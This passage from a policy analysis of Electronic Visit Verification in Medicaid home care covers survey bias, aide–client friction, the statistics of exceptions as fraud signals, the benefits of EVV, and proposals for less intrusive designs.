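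The survey could greatly overstate how many clients stay home more because of EVV if those clients are more likely to answer it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clients are affected, and that half of them answer but only a tenth of the other 900 do. The survey would get 50 answers from affected clients and 90 from the rest, so about 36% of respondents would be affected, although the true share is 10%. The council's result shows that some people go out less, but it is a poor estimate of the national rate.

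Some of these limits come from Medicaid's rules. Gallopyn and Iezzoni point out that many programmes do not authorize help outside the home, a rule aides and clients had quietly ignored. EVV made that harder. A state that wants clients to be able to go out therefore has to change what it pays for as well as its software.

### Strain between client and aide

Under the paper system, aides and clients often adjusted the hours between themselves, which could make timesheets inaccurate without anyone stealing from Medicaid. One worker told Miller and colleagues that she might write down 4:00 as her finishing time after staying until 4:15 to clean out the refrigerator. When a client called to say she was still at church, another aide would come an hour later and record the usual time.

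EVV makes it harder for clients to let aides arrive late or leave early. One client in Gallopyn and Iezzoni's study thought it would be wrong to penalize an aide who takes two buses to work, arrives 15 minutes late and wants to leave 10 minutes early. Another wanted aides to leave once they had finished, and thought that with EVV they would have sat around until the end of the shift. A payer might reasonably object to paying for unworked minutes, but under EVV it might still pay for them while the client has an aide in the house whom she no longer needs.

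Family care is even harder to record with a time clock. Shestack retells the case of Rafaela, from the Data & Society report. Rafaela is paid to care for her mother, Ana, and has two young children. She sometimes brings Ana to her own house, and the app flags the visit. Mateescu argues that EVV has become a way to separate paid from unpaid care more finely, though a daughter may do both in the same hour.

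Several clients said that aides had quit because of EVV. One client in Miller and colleagues' study estimated that at least 70% of the care workers she knew were leaving because of low pay and problems with EVV. Her figure is an impression, and it combines two causes. Aides left this low-paid work in large numbers before EVV, so measuring EVV's effect on turnover would require comparing turnover with and without it.

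### Why honest aides produce exceptions

The table gives four common situations in which an honest aide's record can look the same as a false claim.

| What happened | What the record shows | False claim that could look the same | Evidence that could help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call to check in failed | A visit entered by hand | Nobody came, and the agency typed in a visit | Phone records of the failed call |
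| The aide met the client at a clinic | A GPS flag | The aide checked in from somewhere else | The clinic's appointment record |
| The client needed help at once, so the aide checked in late | A start time corrected by hand | The aide arrived late and claimed the full shift | The client's account |
| The aide forgot to check out | An end time added later | The aide left early and claimed the scheduled hours | Her check-in at the next client's home |

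An exception is evidence of fraud only to the extent that false visits produce exceptions more often than genuine ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 visits are false, and that 30% of false visits and 15% of genuine ones produce an exception. Then 6 false visits and 147 genuine ones will produce exceptions, so an exception raises the chance that a visit is false from 2% to about 4%.

The real rates are unknown, and exceptions could be an even weaker sign than this. Drive-by and client-assisted check-ins produce records without exceptions, while an honest aide may produce exceptions every week if the client has an active life or a poor phone signal. Voice checks can also fail if the client has a speech impairment. A limit on manual entries could therefore penalize agencies for the clients they serve.

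It could also encourage aides to put a clean record ahead of the client's needs. An aide worried about her exception rate can reduce it by checking in before she helps the client to the toilet, or by avoiding trips out.

### What clients and aides gain

The case for EVV is strongest when a client cannot report a missed visit. One client told Miller and colleagues about a 90-year-old neighbour with Alzheimer's disease who couldn't remember whether his aide had visited. His daughter used EVV to find out. The record didn't show whether he had eaten breakfast, but she could call the agency if it showed that nobody had checked in. A paper timesheet might have reached the agency days later, with the missed visit recorded as if it had happened.

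Clients who can speak for themselves may also want support in a dispute. One told Gallopyn and Iezzoni that an aide had not wanted to do all her assigned tasks, and that EVV was useful because aides who didn't stay for their hours wouldn't get paid. Another thought EVV should be a choice, but said she would have liked it for one or two of her past aides. The California Department of Developmental Services similarly tells its clients that EVV is a way to make sure they receive the services they need, and that it doesn't change how or where they receive them. Clients' experiences in other states cast doubt on the second claim.

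A good record can also protect an honest aide. A client in Ohio told Miller and colleagues that neither aides nor clients objected to clocking in, because it helped aides prove they weren't committing fraud. She did object to GPS. In Ming and colleagues' study, one worker took weekly screenshots of her recorded hours, which could serve as proof if her pay was short. The lawyer believed employers would follow the law more closely if they knew workers could keep precise records.

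EVV can also make payroll easier. A worker who often lost her paper timesheets told Gallopyn and Iezzoni that she liked clocking in on her phone, which she always had with her. She no longer had to return timesheets to the agency. In a survey of caregivers by the software company HHAeXchange (2025), 49.3% said technology helped most with scheduling and managing shifts. The company sells such technology, and the question was not specifically about EVV.

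### Less intrusive designs

States can keep some of these benefits while reducing the burden on caregivers and clients. According to Mateescu's report, state policies and software included far more invasive features than the law required. One example is GPS, which the Act leaves optional.

Miller and colleagues recommend that Congress ban GPS tracking and the use of Social Security numbers in EVV, and require that EVV not interfere with clients' control over their own care. They also want CMS to require a grace period for logging in and out, make errors easier to correct, and let aides stay logged in when they go out with a client. Interviewees suggested a grace period of 5 to 15 minutes. This would help an aide whose client needs the toilet when it's time to log in or out, but would make the record slightly less exact.

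Banning GPS involves a harder choice because the alternatives have drawbacks. A landline or a fixed device can't record a shift that starts at a clinic. Manual entry can, but it is weaker evidence of a visit. One client with autism said manual entry had improved her care because telephone calls were stressful for her. A tablet that stays in the home, as one worker suggested to Gallopyn and Iezzoni, would at least keep the app off the aide's own phone.

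Advocates have proposed a compromise, described in The Mighty's *How Electronic Visit Verification Is Violating Privacy Rights and Costing Taxpayers Billions* (2022), that would ban GPS and biometric checks in self-directed programmes but let care agencies keep using them. This fits the interviews, in which agency workers were more often satisfied. However, self-directed clients often employ relatives or friends, who may find it easier to agree on a false claim.

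Corrections could also depend less on the agency. The National Council on Independent Living's *NCIL Position Opposing Electronic Visit Verification* proposes replacing EVV with a shared timesheet that the client and several aides sign. It argues that this is harder to cheat than an electronic system but cites no trial, and clients have sometimes colluded with aides. The timesheet idea may work better as an addition to EVV. If an aide forgets to check out, the client could confirm the time before the agency changes the record, because the client, unlike the agency, was there. A client with dementia would need someone else to do this.

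Giving aides access to their own records would help them challenge mistakes. Ming and colleagues showed workers mock-ups of apps that would add up their hours, estimate their pay and let them compare experiences with employers. Workers liked the idea of knowing more, but worried about extra work and retaliation. An organizer warned that an agency might take distant clients away from aides who claimed their travel time. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (2025) notes that data can draw attention to workers' concerns but also expose sensitive information about them and their clients.

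Exempting live-in caregivers removes the burden where a time clock makes least sense, but it leaves the state without an electronic record of their care. Colorado is now ending its exemption. *Parent caregivers worry about an uncertain future* (Wood, 2026) reports that the state expects this change and a set of service cuts to save more than $50 million combined. The total does not show how much ending the exemption would save, or whether those savings would come from false claims or from real care that families failed to record. *'Medicaid's always got a bullseye on its back'* (Wood, 2026) reports that when the state first proposed the change, caregivers warned that it could force them to choose between getting paid and responding to an urgent need.
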